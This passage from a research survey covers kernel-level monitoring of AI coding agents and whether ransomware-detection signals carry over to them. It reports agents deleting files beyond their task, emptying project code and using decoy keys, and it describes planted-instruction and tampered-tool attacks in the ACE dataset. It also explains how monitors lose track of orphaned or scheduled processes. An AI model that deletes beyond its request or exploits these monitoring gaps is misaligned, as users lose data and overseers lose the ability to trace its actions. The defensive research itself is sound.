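Agent-Warden's mark shows that an agent may have been involved, but not what the agent was asked to do. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) captures model traffic as AgentSight does, and replaces the single mark with a numbered label. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, an eBPF program recognises it by keywords and gives the sending thread the next number. Child processes inherit the number. When a labelled process writes to a file, the number is stored with the file's inode, and a process that later opens or executes the file receives it. Network sockets can also pass it on.

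The numeric labels stay in eBPF maps in the kernel, so each event already has its label when it reaches the program that reads it, and that program does not have to match events by time or text. In one test, five exchanges with the model had the same label, so a label seems to identify a request rather than each tool call made to carry it out.

Bao and colleagues object that AgentSight monitors only the agent's process tree, that its time window is useless for delayed actions, and that similar text does not prove two events concern the same file. In their test, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it with cron, the Linux program that runs scheduled jobs. Cron ran the script an hour later in a process that did not descend from the agent. AgentLoupe still connected the job to the original request through the label on the script. The job was malicious, but AgentSight would also lose track of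 a clean-up job that an agent scheduled in good faith and that emptied the wrong directory overnight.

In a second test, one session wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of project guidance for agents, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

The criticism of AgentSight's design is convincing, but Bao and colleagues leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. Putting a label in every record removes the guesswork from grouping the records, but a label can be wrong, and they have not measured how many of their own links are false or how many true ones are missing. Without those figures, "definitive" is too strong a word for the associations.

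They did compare running times, with five runs per task. The table shows their results beside the original AgentSight figures, which were measured on a different machine and with different repositories.

| Task | AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe without passing labels on | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
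| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Passing labels on adds the most overhead during compilation, which makes very many system calls. The negative figure must be noise, so differences of a point or two between the tools mean little.

### How attribution fails in ordinary use

When a process exits before its children, the kernel gives each child a new parent, often the system's first process or a service manager such as systemd. This routinely happens when an agent starts a development server in the background and the shell that launched it exits. If the server later deletes files, a monitor that traces its chain of parents at that moment reaches systemd without finding the agent.

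Recording ancestry when processes start solves this problem. Argus keeps a set of process IDs that begins with the agent's. When a process in the set creates another, Argus adds the new process's ID and removes it only when that process exits. But if the monitor starts after the agent, it has to build the set from the current process tree, which no longer connects the orphaned server to the agent.

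Agent-Warden also passes its mark on when a process starts, so the server would keep it. But when the server exits, its current parent gets the mark, and Cui and colleagues note that this parent may be systemd. Taken literally, the rule for new processes would then give the mark to every service that systemd starts afterwards.

Attribution can also fail when an agent sends a request to a background service, such as Docker or a database server. Kashyap and colleagues assume that all the actions for a task stay within one process tree, but the service runs outside the agent's tree. AgentLoupe can follow the request through the socket, while Agent-Warden does not track sockets. Once a server has the agent's label, though, the label alone does not show whether the server's next write is for the agent or for another of its many clients.

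Labels that spread through files can also spread far too widely. If an agent adds a line to the user's shell startup file, every new terminal reads that file, and under Agent-Warden's rules everything the user runs there gets the label. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on investigating attacks, calls the general problem a dependency explosion, in which the influence of one event spreads across too many processes and files. Argus has a similar problem. After one command reads a credential file, Argus counts the agent and every command it starts later in the session as influenced by that file.

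AgentLoupe limits the spread of labels by starting a new label with each independent prompt and keeping only a reference to the old one. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clears accumulated labels by starting a fresh subprocess. For someone searching a log after an accident, false links mostly waste time. They do more harm in an automatic alarm, which could attribute the user's own deletions to the agent.

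When several agents run on one machine, process ancestry can separate two harnesses that the user started independently. It helps less when one harness process runs several sub-agents, because all their commands descend from that process. Timing and file names may not separate agents either, since two responses can arrive within the same half second and two agents working on one project are likely to mention the same files. Agent-Warden's formal model has a single yes-or-no mark, so it shows that some monitored agent was involved, but not which one. AgentLoupe uses numbers that can distinguish requests, but when a file with a label from one session reaches another session, the tool blocks the transfer and records a link between the two.

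Labels can also disappear. One of Agent-Warden's two storage methods attaches the label to the copy of a file's inode that the kernel keeps in memory. The kernel discards some of these copies when memory runs short, and a reboot clears them all. The file remains on disk without its label, so the next program to read it doesn't receive the label, and the chain ends there.

Memory shortages are quite likely on a machine with many agents. In AgentCgroup, Zheng and colleagues found that memory limited the number of agents a machine could run before processor time did, with peaks of 2 to 4 GB during tool calls. Storing labels in a separate map avoids losing them in a shortage, but filesystems reuse the inode numbers of deleted files. A monitor that identifies files by inode number therefore has to remove old entries, or it will give a new file the deleted file's label.

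Lost events especially harm attribution. If the monitor builds the process tree outside the kernel, one missing process-start record can disconnect all of that process's descendants from the tree.

### One container per session

A container runs programs with their own view of the system's processes and files, while sharing the host's kernel. If each agent session has its own container, the monitor can identify the session by its container, without time windows or spreading marks. An orphaned process gets a new parent inside the same container, so the monitor can still link it to the right session.

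King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* to collect the ACE dataset of agent sessions, with a separate `strace` log in each container. To check that the logs stayed separate, they ran three sessions at a time in ten trials and marked each session's commands, paths and written data with a distinctive tag. None of the 8,240 recorded events appeared in the wrong session's log. The workload was a synthetic script, but the result should carry over to real agents because it follows from how the kernel confines each container's processes.

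`strace` is slow, but eBPF can use the same boundary. Linux puts each container in its own cgroup, a group of processes that the kernel manages together. Since version 6.0, the kernel can attach an eBPF program on an LSM hook to a single cgroup, so the program never runs for events elsewhere. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) ran two identical containers and monitored one. In a test that created many files, attaching to the cgroup added 7.9% to processor time, compared with 8.6% for checking the cgroup inside the eBPF program and 9.6% for discarding unwanted events afterwards. The difference is small, but an unmonitored container no longer fills the ring buffer with irrelevant records.

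A container identifies the session but not the tool call within it. AgentCgroup's design gives each tool call a nested cgroup to control memory and processor use. A file monitor could read the same cgroup number and assign a deletion to the exact call, even if a background process deleted the file minutes later. The harness or a wrapper around it would have to create the groups.

Containers also do not link a file to its agent after the file leaves the session. If the container shares a project directory with the host, a program on the host can read an agent's file and act on it, and only a label on the file would link that action to the agent. King and colleagues exclude agents that run on a shared machine without a wrapper, agents that were already running when monitoring began, and agents built into code editors or desktop applications. Many people use coding agents in these ways, directly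 on the machine that holds their files.

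## How ransomware detectors recognise mass encryption

Once a monitor has linked file changes to a process, it still has to determine whether they are harmful. Ransomware detectors do this by examining what a process does to many files in a short time. This works because encryption changes a file's content in ways that ordinary editing rarely does, and because an attacker has to encrypt many files before a victim will pay.

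### Changes to a file's content

Entropy measures how evenly a piece of data uses the 256 possible byte values. Scaife and colleagues compute it as

*H* = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p<sub>i</sub>*),

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of bytes with the value *i*, and the sum runs from *i* = 0 to 255. The result is in bits per byte. A file that repeats a single byte value has an entropy of 0. If two values each make up half of the file, the entropy is 1, and if all 256 are equally common, it is 8. English prose usually scores between 4 and 5, because it uses few different characters and some of them, such as the space and the letter e, far more often than others. Encryption removes these patterns, so ciphertext (encrypted data) comes very close to 8.

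Like encrypted files, compressed archives have high entropy, typically above 7.9 bits per byte. Compression removes repetition, which leaves data that looks almost random. A detector that flagged every high-entropy write would flag every zip file and most photos.

Comparing the data before and after a change works better. Kharraz, Arshad and colleagues, in *UNVEIL* (2016), traced the ransomware CryptoWall as it read the first 4,096 bytes of a design file, with an entropy of 5.21, and wrote them back with an entropy of 7.04. The rise is clear, but pure ciphertext of that length should average about 7.95, and the paper does not explain the difference. Shorter writes have lower entropy because *n* bytes can contain at most *n* different values, which limits their entropy to log<sub>2</sub> *n*. Even a perfectly encrypted 64-byte write cannot score above 6.

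The rise in entropy is also small when the original file was already compressed, as most office documents are. The four formats that ransomware attacked most often in tests by Scaife and colleagues, `.pdf`, `.odt`, `.docx` and `.pptx`, are all compressed. Their detector, CryptoDrop, therefore treats a process as suspicious when the average entropy of everything it has written exceeds the average of everything it has read by as little as 0.1 bits.

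A plain average would be misleading, because ransomware often leaves a short text file with payment instructions in every directory. CryptoDrop gives each read or write the weight

*w* = 0.125 × [*e*] × *b*,

where [*e*] is the entropy rounded to the nearest whole number and *b* is the number of bytes. Suppose a process writes a 1,000-byte note with an entropy of 4.3 and 100,000 bytes of ciphertext with an entropy of 7.99. The weights are 500 and 100,000, so the weighted average is 7.97. Without weights it would be 6.15, and the note would hide most of the rise.

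Entropy depends only on how often each byte value occurs, so it cannot show whether a file's new content is related to the old. To check this, CryptoDrop uses sdhash, a program that computes short digests that are similar for similar files. Comparing two digests gives a score from 0 to 100. A report with one new paragraph still shares most of its content with the earlier version, while an encrypted copy should score close to 0, as two unrelated blocks of random data would.

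The detector needs a digest from before the change, and sdhash cannot score files below 512 bytes. The size limit delayed the detection of CTB-Locker, which attacks text files from smallest to largest. One sample destroyed 29 files, 26 of them under 512 bytes, before CryptoDrop stopped it. When Scaife and colleagues removed the small files and ran the sample again, it destroyed seven files.

Encryption also changes a file's apparent type. Many formats have fixed byte sequences in known positions, called magic numbers, which the Unix program `file` uses to identify types such as "Microsoft Word 2007+". Encryption removes these sequences, so `file` usually reports only "data". A single change of type means little, since a program may save an old document in a newer format, but the same change in hundreds of files is unusual. CryptoDrop also counts how many types a process reads and how many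 it writes. A word processor may read pictures and sound files and write one document. The difference is much larger for ransomware, which reads every type it can find and writes files that all look like random data.

### Patterns across many files

Kharraz and colleagues' system, UNVEIL, records the process, file, operation and entropy of each file-system request. It sorts the requests by file and time, then looks for a sequence of operations that repeats across files. These sequences include overwriting a file in place, writing an encrypted copy and deleting the original, and writing an encrypted copy and overwriting the original before deleting it to prevent recovery from the disk.

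Ransomware repeats these sequences across many files, unlike most ordinary programs. PowerPoint also reads and overwrites a file when someone adds a picture, but usually one file at a time. 7-Zip, a compression program, reads many files and writes high-entropy data, but by default it leaves the originals unchanged. If a user tells a compression program to delete the originals afterwards, its file operations match ransomware's, and Kharraz and colleagues accept that this could cause a false alarm.

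A detector that compares old and new content has to match each encrypted file to its original. Of the 492 ransomware samples that Scaife and colleagues tested, 63 wrote the encrypted data to a separate file, so no single file changed from readable to encrypted. Forty-one of them then moved the new file over the original, so CryptoDrop could link the two. For the other 22, CryptoDrop had to rely on the large number of deletions and high-entropy writes.

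Bulk renaming is common because ransomware often gives encrypted files a new suffix. For *Leveraging eBPF and AI for Ransomware Nose Out*, Sekar, Kulkarni and Kuri (2024) attached eBPF programs to all 336 system call entry tracepoints on a test machine and ran several kinds of ransomware. REvil, HelloKitty and WannaCry all opened, wrote and renamed files very frequently. REvil and WannaCry also made many deletions, which the researchers attribute to temporary files created during encryption. They compared about 30 seconds of ransomware activity, which encrypted 1.5 GB, with 30 seconds of normal use. That comparison does not show how well system call counts separate ransomware from a software installation, which can also create, rename and delete thousands of files.

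Attacks also spread across many directories, but in no standard order. In CryptoDrop's tests, on a machine with 511 directories, TeslaCrypt started with the deepest directories, GPcode worked down from the top, and CTB-Locker jumped between directories because it chose files by size. A detector can therefore count the directories in which a process changes files, but it cannot rely on a particular order. Reading files across many directories is weak evidence by itself, because backup programs and search indexers do it too.

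Decoy files are files that nobody has a reason to change. UNVEIL fills its test machines with decoys that contain sentences collected from the web and have plausible names and varied dates. Kharraz and colleagues argue that harmless software on such a machine has no real reason to modify them. This is less certain in a real home directory, where a batch converter may process every file in a folder, including the decoys.

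Decoys on a real machine also give no warning until the ransomware reaches one. If there are *N* real files and *k* decoys, and the ransomware takes them in random order, it will encrypt *N*/(*k* + 1) real files on average before it touches a decoy. With 5,000 real files and 50 decoys, that is 98 files. Placing decoys where an attack is likely to begin would help, but TeslaCrypt, GPcode and CTB-Locker follow different routes, so no single location suits them all.

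### From signals to a score

CryptoDrop uses a Windows kernel driver to monitor the user's documents folder and keeps a score for each process, adding points for every suspicious operation. At 200 points, CryptoDrop pauses the process's disk access and asks the user whether to let it continue. If a process has shown a rise in entropy, a loss of similarity and a change of file type, CryptoDrop adds extra points and lowers the threshold for that process.

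As a simplified example with invented values, suppose each of those three signals adds 10 points per file to the score and a deletion adds 5, with no extra points for the combination.

| What the process does to each file | Points per file | Files until the score reaches 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypts a text document in place | 30 | 7 |
| Writes an encrypted copy and deletes the original | 15 | 14 |
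| Saves a document in a new format | 10 | 20 |
| Deletes a temporary file | 5 | 40 |

Ransomware reaches the threshold soonest, but the converter and the clean-up script also reach it if they run for long enough. CryptoDrop has the same weakness because its scores cover everything a process has done since it started. In one test, someone entered columns of numbers in Excel, made two charts and saved the file a few times. This fairly light work raised Excel's score to 150, three quarters of CryptoDrop's threshold, and a full day of editing might well have set off an alarm. Adobe Lightroom scored 107 after importing and adjusting 1,073 photos. Microsoft Word scored 0, as did ImageMagick, which rotated the same photos and saved them in place. These sessions lasted tens of minutes, while CryptoDrop generally caught ransomware within seconds.

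One remedy is to count only recent activity. *SHIELD* (Raz, Charan and colleagues, 2025) argues against fixed time windows because the amount of disk activity in a given time varies greatly between programs. Its system instead groups a fixed number of disk actions, such as 20. The results then depend less on the speed of the machine, but the detector can no longer use the speed of disk activity as a clue.

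Scaife and colleagues argue that a harmless program is very unlikely to show all three main signals, because the separate false-alarm probabilities multiply. If each signal wrongly appeared in 10% of programs, all three would appear in 0.1%. But this calculation assumes that the signals are independent, and they are not. Compressing a text file in place raises its entropy, changes its type and removes its similarity to the old version in one step. None of the 30 ordinary programs in their tests showed all three signals, but the only dedicated compression program among them was 7-Zip, which kept the original files.

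### The first detectors

Scaife and colleagues published CryptoDrop in 2016. They collected 2,663 samples from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus scanners, and discarded the 2,171 that modified no files. They ran the remaining 492 on a Windows 7 virtual machine with 5,099 documents. CryptoDrop stopped every sample, after a median of 10 lost files and a maximum of 33. It observed all three main signals in 93% of the samples.

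CryptoDrop raised one false alarm among the 30 ordinary programs, when 7-Zip archived the whole documents folder. Scaife and colleagues consider this alarm desirable, because CryptoDrop cannot determine whether the user intended a bulk change. The unoptimised prototype added 9 milliseconds to each write and 16 milliseconds to each rename. Unlike later systems such as ShieldFS, it did not restore the lost files.

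Kharraz and colleagues built UNVEIL, also published in 2016, to analyse suspicious programs in a sandbox, so it did not protect a computer in use. They ran 148,223 malware samples from a feed covering May 2015 to February 2016, and UNVEIL identified 13,637 as ransomware, including some that locked the screen instead of encrypting files. For 72% of the 13,637, no scanner on VirusTotal recognised the sample when it was first submitted.

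The researchers reported a detection rate of 96.3% and no false alarms. Both figures rest on partial checks, since nobody could inspect 148,223 samples by hand. When the researchers looked for file-encrypting ransomware that UNVEIL had missed, they excluded every sample that no antivirus scanner recognised as malware, so a new family that both UNVEIL and the scanners missed would not have counted as a miss. UNVEIL classified file-encrypting samples by their sequence of operations alone, and the researchers used entropy to check the results.

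They also ran 149 harmless programs, including tools for compression, encryption and secure deletion, and got no false alarms. This is reassuring for a malware laboratory, but it is weak evidence about a computer someone is using, because most ordinary programs exit or wait for input when a sandbox starts them with nobody at the keyboard.

### Detectors on Linux

Nose Out, the system by Sekar, Kulkarni and Kuri, has two stages. When a program starts, an eBPF program reports it to a Python script, which compares the program's hash with those of 777,073 known malware samples. If there is no match, the second stage counts the files the process creates by looking for the create flag in `openat` calls. Once the count passes a threshold, the script reads the new files and kills the process if a text classifier identifies any of them as a ransom note.

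The paper's headline accuracy of 99.76% measures how well the text classifier separated 177 ransom notes from newsgroup posts, README files and scripts, not how many ransomware attacks the system stopped. Even for the classifier, the figure looks too high. The paper describes a test on 30% of the files, which would include about 53 notes, yet the reported recall (the share of notes found) of 99.44% matches 176 out of all 177. The test therefore seems to have included notes used to train the classifier.

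The live test gives a better idea of the system's performance, although it covered only four samples.

| Ransomware | Time to detection | Files affected |
|---|---|---|
| HelloKitty | 1.0 seconds | 0.07% |
| REvil | 2.5 seconds | 0.39% |
| IceFire | 5.4 seconds | 0.56% |
| Kuiper | Not detected | 100% |

The Kuiper result shows the risk of relying on a single sign. Also, a ransom note is a useful warning only if the ransomware writes it early, and some families write it only after they finish encrypting a directory.

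Begovic, Al-Ali and Malluhi (2025), in *Exploiting ftrace's function_graph Tracer Features for Machine Learning*, tried to detect encryption itself. The tracer, built into Linux, records which kernel functions call which others and how long each call takes. The researchers ran scripts that either encrypted files or only read and wrote them, using a collection of 39,939 files on kernel versions from 4.11 to 6.2. They trained several models on features such as how often each function ran. The best model classified 99.28% of the test cases correctly, with an AUROC of 0.9994. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

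These figures measure how well the model distinguishes encryption from plain file access, and the data came from scripted tasks, with no ransomware attacks. The model may partly have learned to recognise particular encryption tools. In a second experiment, similar traces were enough to identify which of 21 tasks was running with reasonable accuracy, and because the researchers split the data at random, the same tools probably appeared in both training and test data. The paper also gives figures for how much each group of features contributes, but it describes them as placeholders, so they are not evidence. Begovic and colleagues acknowledge that the tracer's overhead limits its use in real time.

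A month later, the same researchers used this kind of tracing in a system that blocks writes. Begovic, Al-Ali and Malluhi (2026), in *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System to Combat Ransomware's Capability*, combine a small set of rules with a machine learning model. Both use the same 36 features, 27 of which count calls to particular kernel functions. The risk of a write is

*R* = *P*<sub>enc</sub> × *I*,

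where *P*<sub>enc</sub> is the estimated probability that the process is encrypting and *I* is the harm that encryption would do in that location. If the risk is too high, the system switches a rule in SELinux, a Linux security module, and SELinux refuses further writes. An administrator can approve exceptions. In the tests, one user could encrypt files with OpenSSL in their home directory, but SELinux blocked the same command in a shared directory. The detector gave both commands a probability of about 0.95, so the difference came entirely from the administrator's rule.

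The combined system had an F1 score of 0.98. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, here the share of encryption cases that the system catches. The system took a median of 17 milliseconds to decide, and three ransomware families wrote between 10 and 20 KB before it first blocked them. Brodzik and colleagues, who moved detection into the kernel for faster decisions, reported a score of 0.998 for their decision tree, but they used different data, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

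The false positive rate was 1–2% for the model and 0.5–1% for the rules. The false alarms came from creating archives with `tar`, synchronising files with `rsync`, building software and setting up Python environments. Begovic and colleagues explain that these jobs cause short bursts of file operations like those of fast ransomware. The prototype used 31 to 35 GiB of memory, about half the test machine's total, and often pushed the processor close to full load.

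Some details of the evaluation are inconsistent. The paper states in one place that the model was trained without ransomware, and in another that ransomware contributed a few data points. It also chooses the alarm threshold with a formula that adds 10 points for each attack caught and deducts 50 for each one missed and 1 for each false alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, recall and precision were both 0.97, so for every 100 attacks there would be 97 caught, 3 missed and about 3 false alarms, or 817 points. At 0.3, recall was 0.99 and precision 0.95, which gives about 935 points. The lower threshold therefore scores higher, but the paper reports the opposite. The blocking mechanism is convincing as a prototype, but the accuracy figures need an independent test, especially as the paper withholds the names of the three ransomware families.

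### Why laboratory accuracy may not hold

The ransomware in these tests is less varied than the sample counts suggest. TeslaCrypt and CTB-Locker made up 55% of the 492 samples used to test CryptoDrop. Scaife and colleagues point out that samples from one family tend to behave alike, and they consider the number of families, 14, more important than the number of samples. The live tests on Linux covered only four samples for Nose Out and three families for the access control system.

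The test machines were also less busy than a computer in normal use, where an attack would take place alongside updates, file synchronisation and whatever the user was doing. The CryptoDrop tests ran with the firewall and antivirus software switched off, and the machine was restored to a clean state after each sample.

*On the Generalizability of Machine Learning-based Ransomware Detection in Block Storage* (Reategui, Pletka and Diamantopoulos, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that accuracy can drop outside the original test conditions. The paper studies detectors that monitor reads and writes to numbered disk blocks, without information about the file or process involved. An earlier method of this kind had an F1 score of 98% on NTFS, the usual Windows filesystem. When trained on NTFS and tested on two Linux filesystems, it scored 74% on ext4 and 70% on XFS.

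Ordinary work that was missing from the training data caused even more trouble. The earlier method raised false alarms on 5% of the test cases for file compression, 39% for the database MySQL and 93% for the database PostgreSQL. Reategui and colleagues then improved the features and added MySQL activity to the training data. False alarms on MySQL fell below 1%, but PostgreSQL, which was still missing from the training data, set off false alarms in 31% of cases on ext4 and 55% on XFS.

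Some of the false positives arose because the model relied on incidental details. When the researchers removed the 12 least useful features, the false positive rate for PostgreSQL on XFS fell from 55% to under 20%, with little effect on performance on the original test data. Many of the unreliable features described block positions and transfer sizes, which depend on the filesystem and on how full the disk is. A monitor that observes system calls does not need these features.

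CryptoDrop examines data before disk encryption, so its entropy signal also works on encrypted disks. Reategui and colleagues found that harmless data has high entropy by the time it reaches such a disk. A model trained on an unencrypted ext4 disk and tested on an encrypted one missed 30% of ransomware activity and flagged 59% of harmless activity.

But moving the monitor closer to the program does not solve the PostgreSQL problem, because a model of system calls can also misclassify unfamiliar bulk work as an attack, as the access control system did with `tar` and `rsync`. Broader training data helps. When Reategui and colleagues trained on all three filesystems, the median F1 score rose to 99.5% and the median false positive rate fell to 0.3%.

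Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% can be too high for a monitor that runs all day. A detector that decides every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day, so it would raise about 52 false alarms a day on a machine with no ransomware. The F1 score does not reflect this because the test used equal amounts of harmful and harmless activity. On such a test, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases has a precision of 99%, meaning that 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one case in 10,000 is an attack, the same detector's precision is about 1%. Requiring several suspicious windows in a row would reduce false alarms, but each extra window gives the ransomware another five seconds to encrypt files.

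## Which ransomware signals work on agents

Ransomware detectors use signals designed to catch a program that encrypts many files. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents mostly overwrote, emptied or deleted files instead, and some leaked secrets. The table below rates how well each signal would catch these harms. Most ratings are inferences from how the signal works, because researchers tested the detectors on ransomware and desktop software.

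| Signal | Deletion | Overwriting | Truncation | Leaking | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in entropy | No | Rarely | No | No | Inference |
| Loss of similarity to the old content | No | Partly | No | No | Inference |
| Change of file type | No | Rarely | Partly | No | Inference |
| Many deletions in a short time | Partly | No | No | No | Inference; measurements show that small unwanted deletions are common in some tasks |
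| Many renames | No | Partly | No | No | Inference |
| Changes in many directories | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Inference |
| Reads in many directories | No | No | No | No | Measurements of how much agents search |
| Decoys | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Inference for files; a small experiment with credentials |
| Ransom note or known suffix | No | No | No | No | Inference |

### Changes to content

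Entropy is the main signal of encryption, but it is the ransomware signal that works least well on agents. The line `raise NotImplementedError`, a typical Python placeholder, has an entropy of 3.8 bits per byte, slightly less than ordinary English prose. An emptied file has no bytes to measure, and invented data in a spreadsheet looks about as random as the real data it replaces. None of these changes would noticeably raise entropy, so it would help only if an agent misused a compression or encryption tool.

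Entropy also rises during harmless development work. When an agent runs `git add`, Git reads the source files and stores compressed copies. An entropy detector would therefore miss most of the damage and still raise false alarms.

Similarity is more useful, because a placeholder has almost nothing in common with the code it replaces. But sdhash needs at least 512 bytes, and many placeholders are shorter. Checking the file size is simpler and needs no digest. If a file shrinks from 20,000 bytes to 25, most of its content is gone. The same check detects truncation. It would also flag an agent that was asked to split a large file into smaller ones, so the monitor would have to look for the missing text elsewhere in the project.

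### Counts, breadth and decoys

Counting deletions requires no information about file content, so it can catch an agent that empties a home directory. Some ransomware detectors also require a condition that such an agent would not meet. *A Hybrid Framework For Crypto-Ransomware Detection In Enterprise Shared Storage* (Hatungimana, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes an earlier system called REDFISH, which monitors shared network drives. It raises an alarm when a set number of deletions occur within a short time and the average rate of reading and writing is also high. `rm -rf` deletes files without reading or writing their content, so REDFISH would probably miss it. Removing the read and write condition would fix this, but the detector would then also raise an alarm for every large clean-up.

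No threshold on the count will catch small mistakes. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents overstep their task, using four harnesses and models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the newest. In 3.5% to 24% of runs on file management tasks, depending on the harness and model, the agents deleted at least one file they had not been asked to delete. The rate was 0% to 3.5% for tasks that involved running or testing code, and at most 0.5% for tasks that involved writing it.

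In one file management task, the researchers moved a file from another repository into a package and asked the agent to remove the file that did not belong. Some agents removed the wrong file without checking which files the rest of the package imported. The right and wrong answers each take one deletion, so counting deletions does not distinguish them.

Ransomware also reads files in many directories, but so do agents. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents used about 43% of their turns on a set of benchmarks to list directories and search file contents. On a collection of office documents, they used between 57% and 89%, depending on the model and how the researchers had arranged the files. A monitor that treated broad reading as suspicious would flag most sessions. Broad reading doesn't help detect leaks either, since an agent can leak a key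 after reading one file.

Changes in many directories are better evidence, particularly outside the project. An agent fixing a web application has little reason to rewrite files in the user's photo folder. But more than half of the harm in the reports occurred inside the project directory, where an agent may have good reason to change everything.

Decoys are useful as a signal because legitimate programs are supposed to leave them alone, but a legitimate agent can still use one. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a legitimate agent had the correct access key in its prompt, yet it fetched a page that offered a decoy key, used that key and lost its access. In another run with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the decoy key and did not use it. Each was a single run with a small model, so the experiment shows that such false alarms occur but not how often. An attacking agent may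 also ignore decoys, as one did in another of Ghifiardi's tests because it found a real key first.

Decoy files would probably work best if they were outside the project and triggered an alarm only when changed or deleted. Inside the project, a formatter may rewrite a decoy along with the real files, and an alarm on reads would go off whenever a text search came across a decoy. A decoy in each main folder of the home directory would at least catch a misdirected `rm -rf`, but only when the command reached that folder.

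### Ordinary work in bulk

Many of the jobs that developers give to agents change files in bulk. The effects in this table follow from how the tools work.

| Job | What happens to the files | Signals it can set off |
|---|---|---|
| Installing dependencies | The installer creates thousands of files in many directories and may delete an older version | Breadth, sometimes deletions |
| Cleaning a build | The build tool deletes all compiled output, often a whole directory tree | Deletions |
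| Switching branches | Git deletes, creates or replaces every tracked file that differs between the branches | Deletions, breadth, loss of similarity |
| Reformatting a codebase | The formatter reads each source file and writes a new version under the same name | Breadth, bulk overwriting |

Switching branches is probably the hardest of these for a ransomware detector. If two branches differ in 3,000 files, Git replaces or removes 3,000 of the user's files within seconds, although it can restore every committed version.

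Ransomware researchers have mostly tested for false alarms with software other than AI agents. *DEFEAT* used 46 samples of harmless activity from popular Windows programs and from encryption and compression tools. Raz and colleagues used ten programs, including a disk-wiping tool, 7-Zip and the encryption program VeraCrypt. *Peeler* relies on the observation that encryption and compression tools work on a limited number of files, which is not true of a code formatter or a Git branch switch.

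*ranDecepter* (2025) ran 45 desktop applications and flagged none of them when they created files, because, it reports, they produced neither ransom notes nor files with known ransomware suffixes. An agent that erased a home directory wouldn't produce these either, so for agents the lack of flags is as much a sign that the signals miss damage as that they avoid false alarms.

Hatungimana and colleagues warn that traffic recorded from real users may contain nothing that resembles ransomware, in which case a model can learn the habits of one office instead of the signs of an attack. They therefore chose 15 harmless applications that resemble ransomware. A test set for agents needs harmless cases chosen the same way. Those in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding unapproved agents on company computers, are a suitable start. They include installing an npm package, cloning a Git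 repository and building .NET and Go projects, each with an empty cache.

Little data has been published on what agents normally do to files. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released records of about 4,300 sessions and 430,000 tool calls from their own use of Claude Code and Codex, but the records do not include system calls. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) sorted agents' tool calls by purpose, with standard categories for managing dependencies and for file operations, including deletion. Deleting files is therefore a routine part of agents' work, but the categories do not show how many files one call removes.

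### Two deletions with the same trace

Suppose two users each have a folder named `reports/` with two files in it. One asks an agent to delete the folder because the files are already in an archive. The other asks an agent to tidy up the project, and the agent decides that the folder is clutter. Both agents run `rm -r reports`. In simplified form, the kernel receives these calls:

| Deletion the user asked for | Deletion the user did not want |
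|---|---|
| `openat("reports")` returns 3 | `openat("reports")` returns 3 |
| `getdents64(3)` lists `q1.csv`, `q2.csv` | `getdents64(3)` lists `q1.csv`, `q2.csv` |
| `unlinkat(3, "q1.csv")` returns 0 | `unlinkat(3, "q1.csv")` returns 0 |
| `unlinkat(3, "q2.csv")` returns 0 | `unlinkat(3, "q2.csv")` returns 0 |
| `unlinkat("reports", AT_REMOVEDIR)` returns 0 | `unlinkat("reports", AT_REMOVEDIR)` returns 0 |

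The program, paths, order and results are identical in both sessions, so a detector that receives only these calls must give both the same score. A better model or more training data would not help, because the difference lies in what the users requested and whether another copy of the files exists. Cui and colleagues accept this limit and do not try to infer the intent behind the prompt.

A longer record of file activity can sometimes help. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. A monitor that had logged every file creation since the start of the session could have distinguished the agent's files from the user's. Warning only when an agent deletes files it did not create would also prevent many false alarms from temporary files and build output. But this rule would not distinguish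 between the two deletions of `reports/`, since the user created both folders. In another report, the user asked for files to be archived and the agent deleted them. The monitor would need access to the request to recognise that mistake.

### Kernel evidence from 4,047 agent sessions

The ACE dataset by King and colleagues is the largest test of kernel evidence on agents. It covers 4,047 sessions and 17 threat models, each combining an attack route with a type of harm. In some sessions, the researchers tampered with an add-on server that provides tools to the agent. In others, they planted instructions in a file, a web page, a retrieved document or the agent's memory file, or put the malicious request in the user's prompt.

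The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. `strace` recorded 15 kinds of system call, and the detectors judged each session after it had ended. They used three sets of evidence:

- **Kernel view:** counts and rates of system calls, and the number of different paths and network addresses.
- **Application view:** the prompt, the descriptions of the available tools, and the agent's tool calls and results.
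- **Combined view:** both of the above.

The researchers counted a session as malicious only if they could confirm from the logs that the attack had taken effect. They classed 1,358 sessions as malicious and 2,293 as harmless, including 1,002 in which the agent never triggered the planted attack. They left out 396 unclear sessions, but counting most of these as malicious in a separate check changed the scores little.

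In the most informative test, King and colleagues divided the attacks into seven families, trained each detector on six and tested it on the seventh, so that the test attacks were of an unfamiliar kind. The table shows the average AUROC for some of the detectors. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and TabPFN is a neural network for tables of numbers. The three models listed just before Falco are language models that read the evidence as text.

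| Detector | Application view | Kernel view | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B, given labelled examples | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
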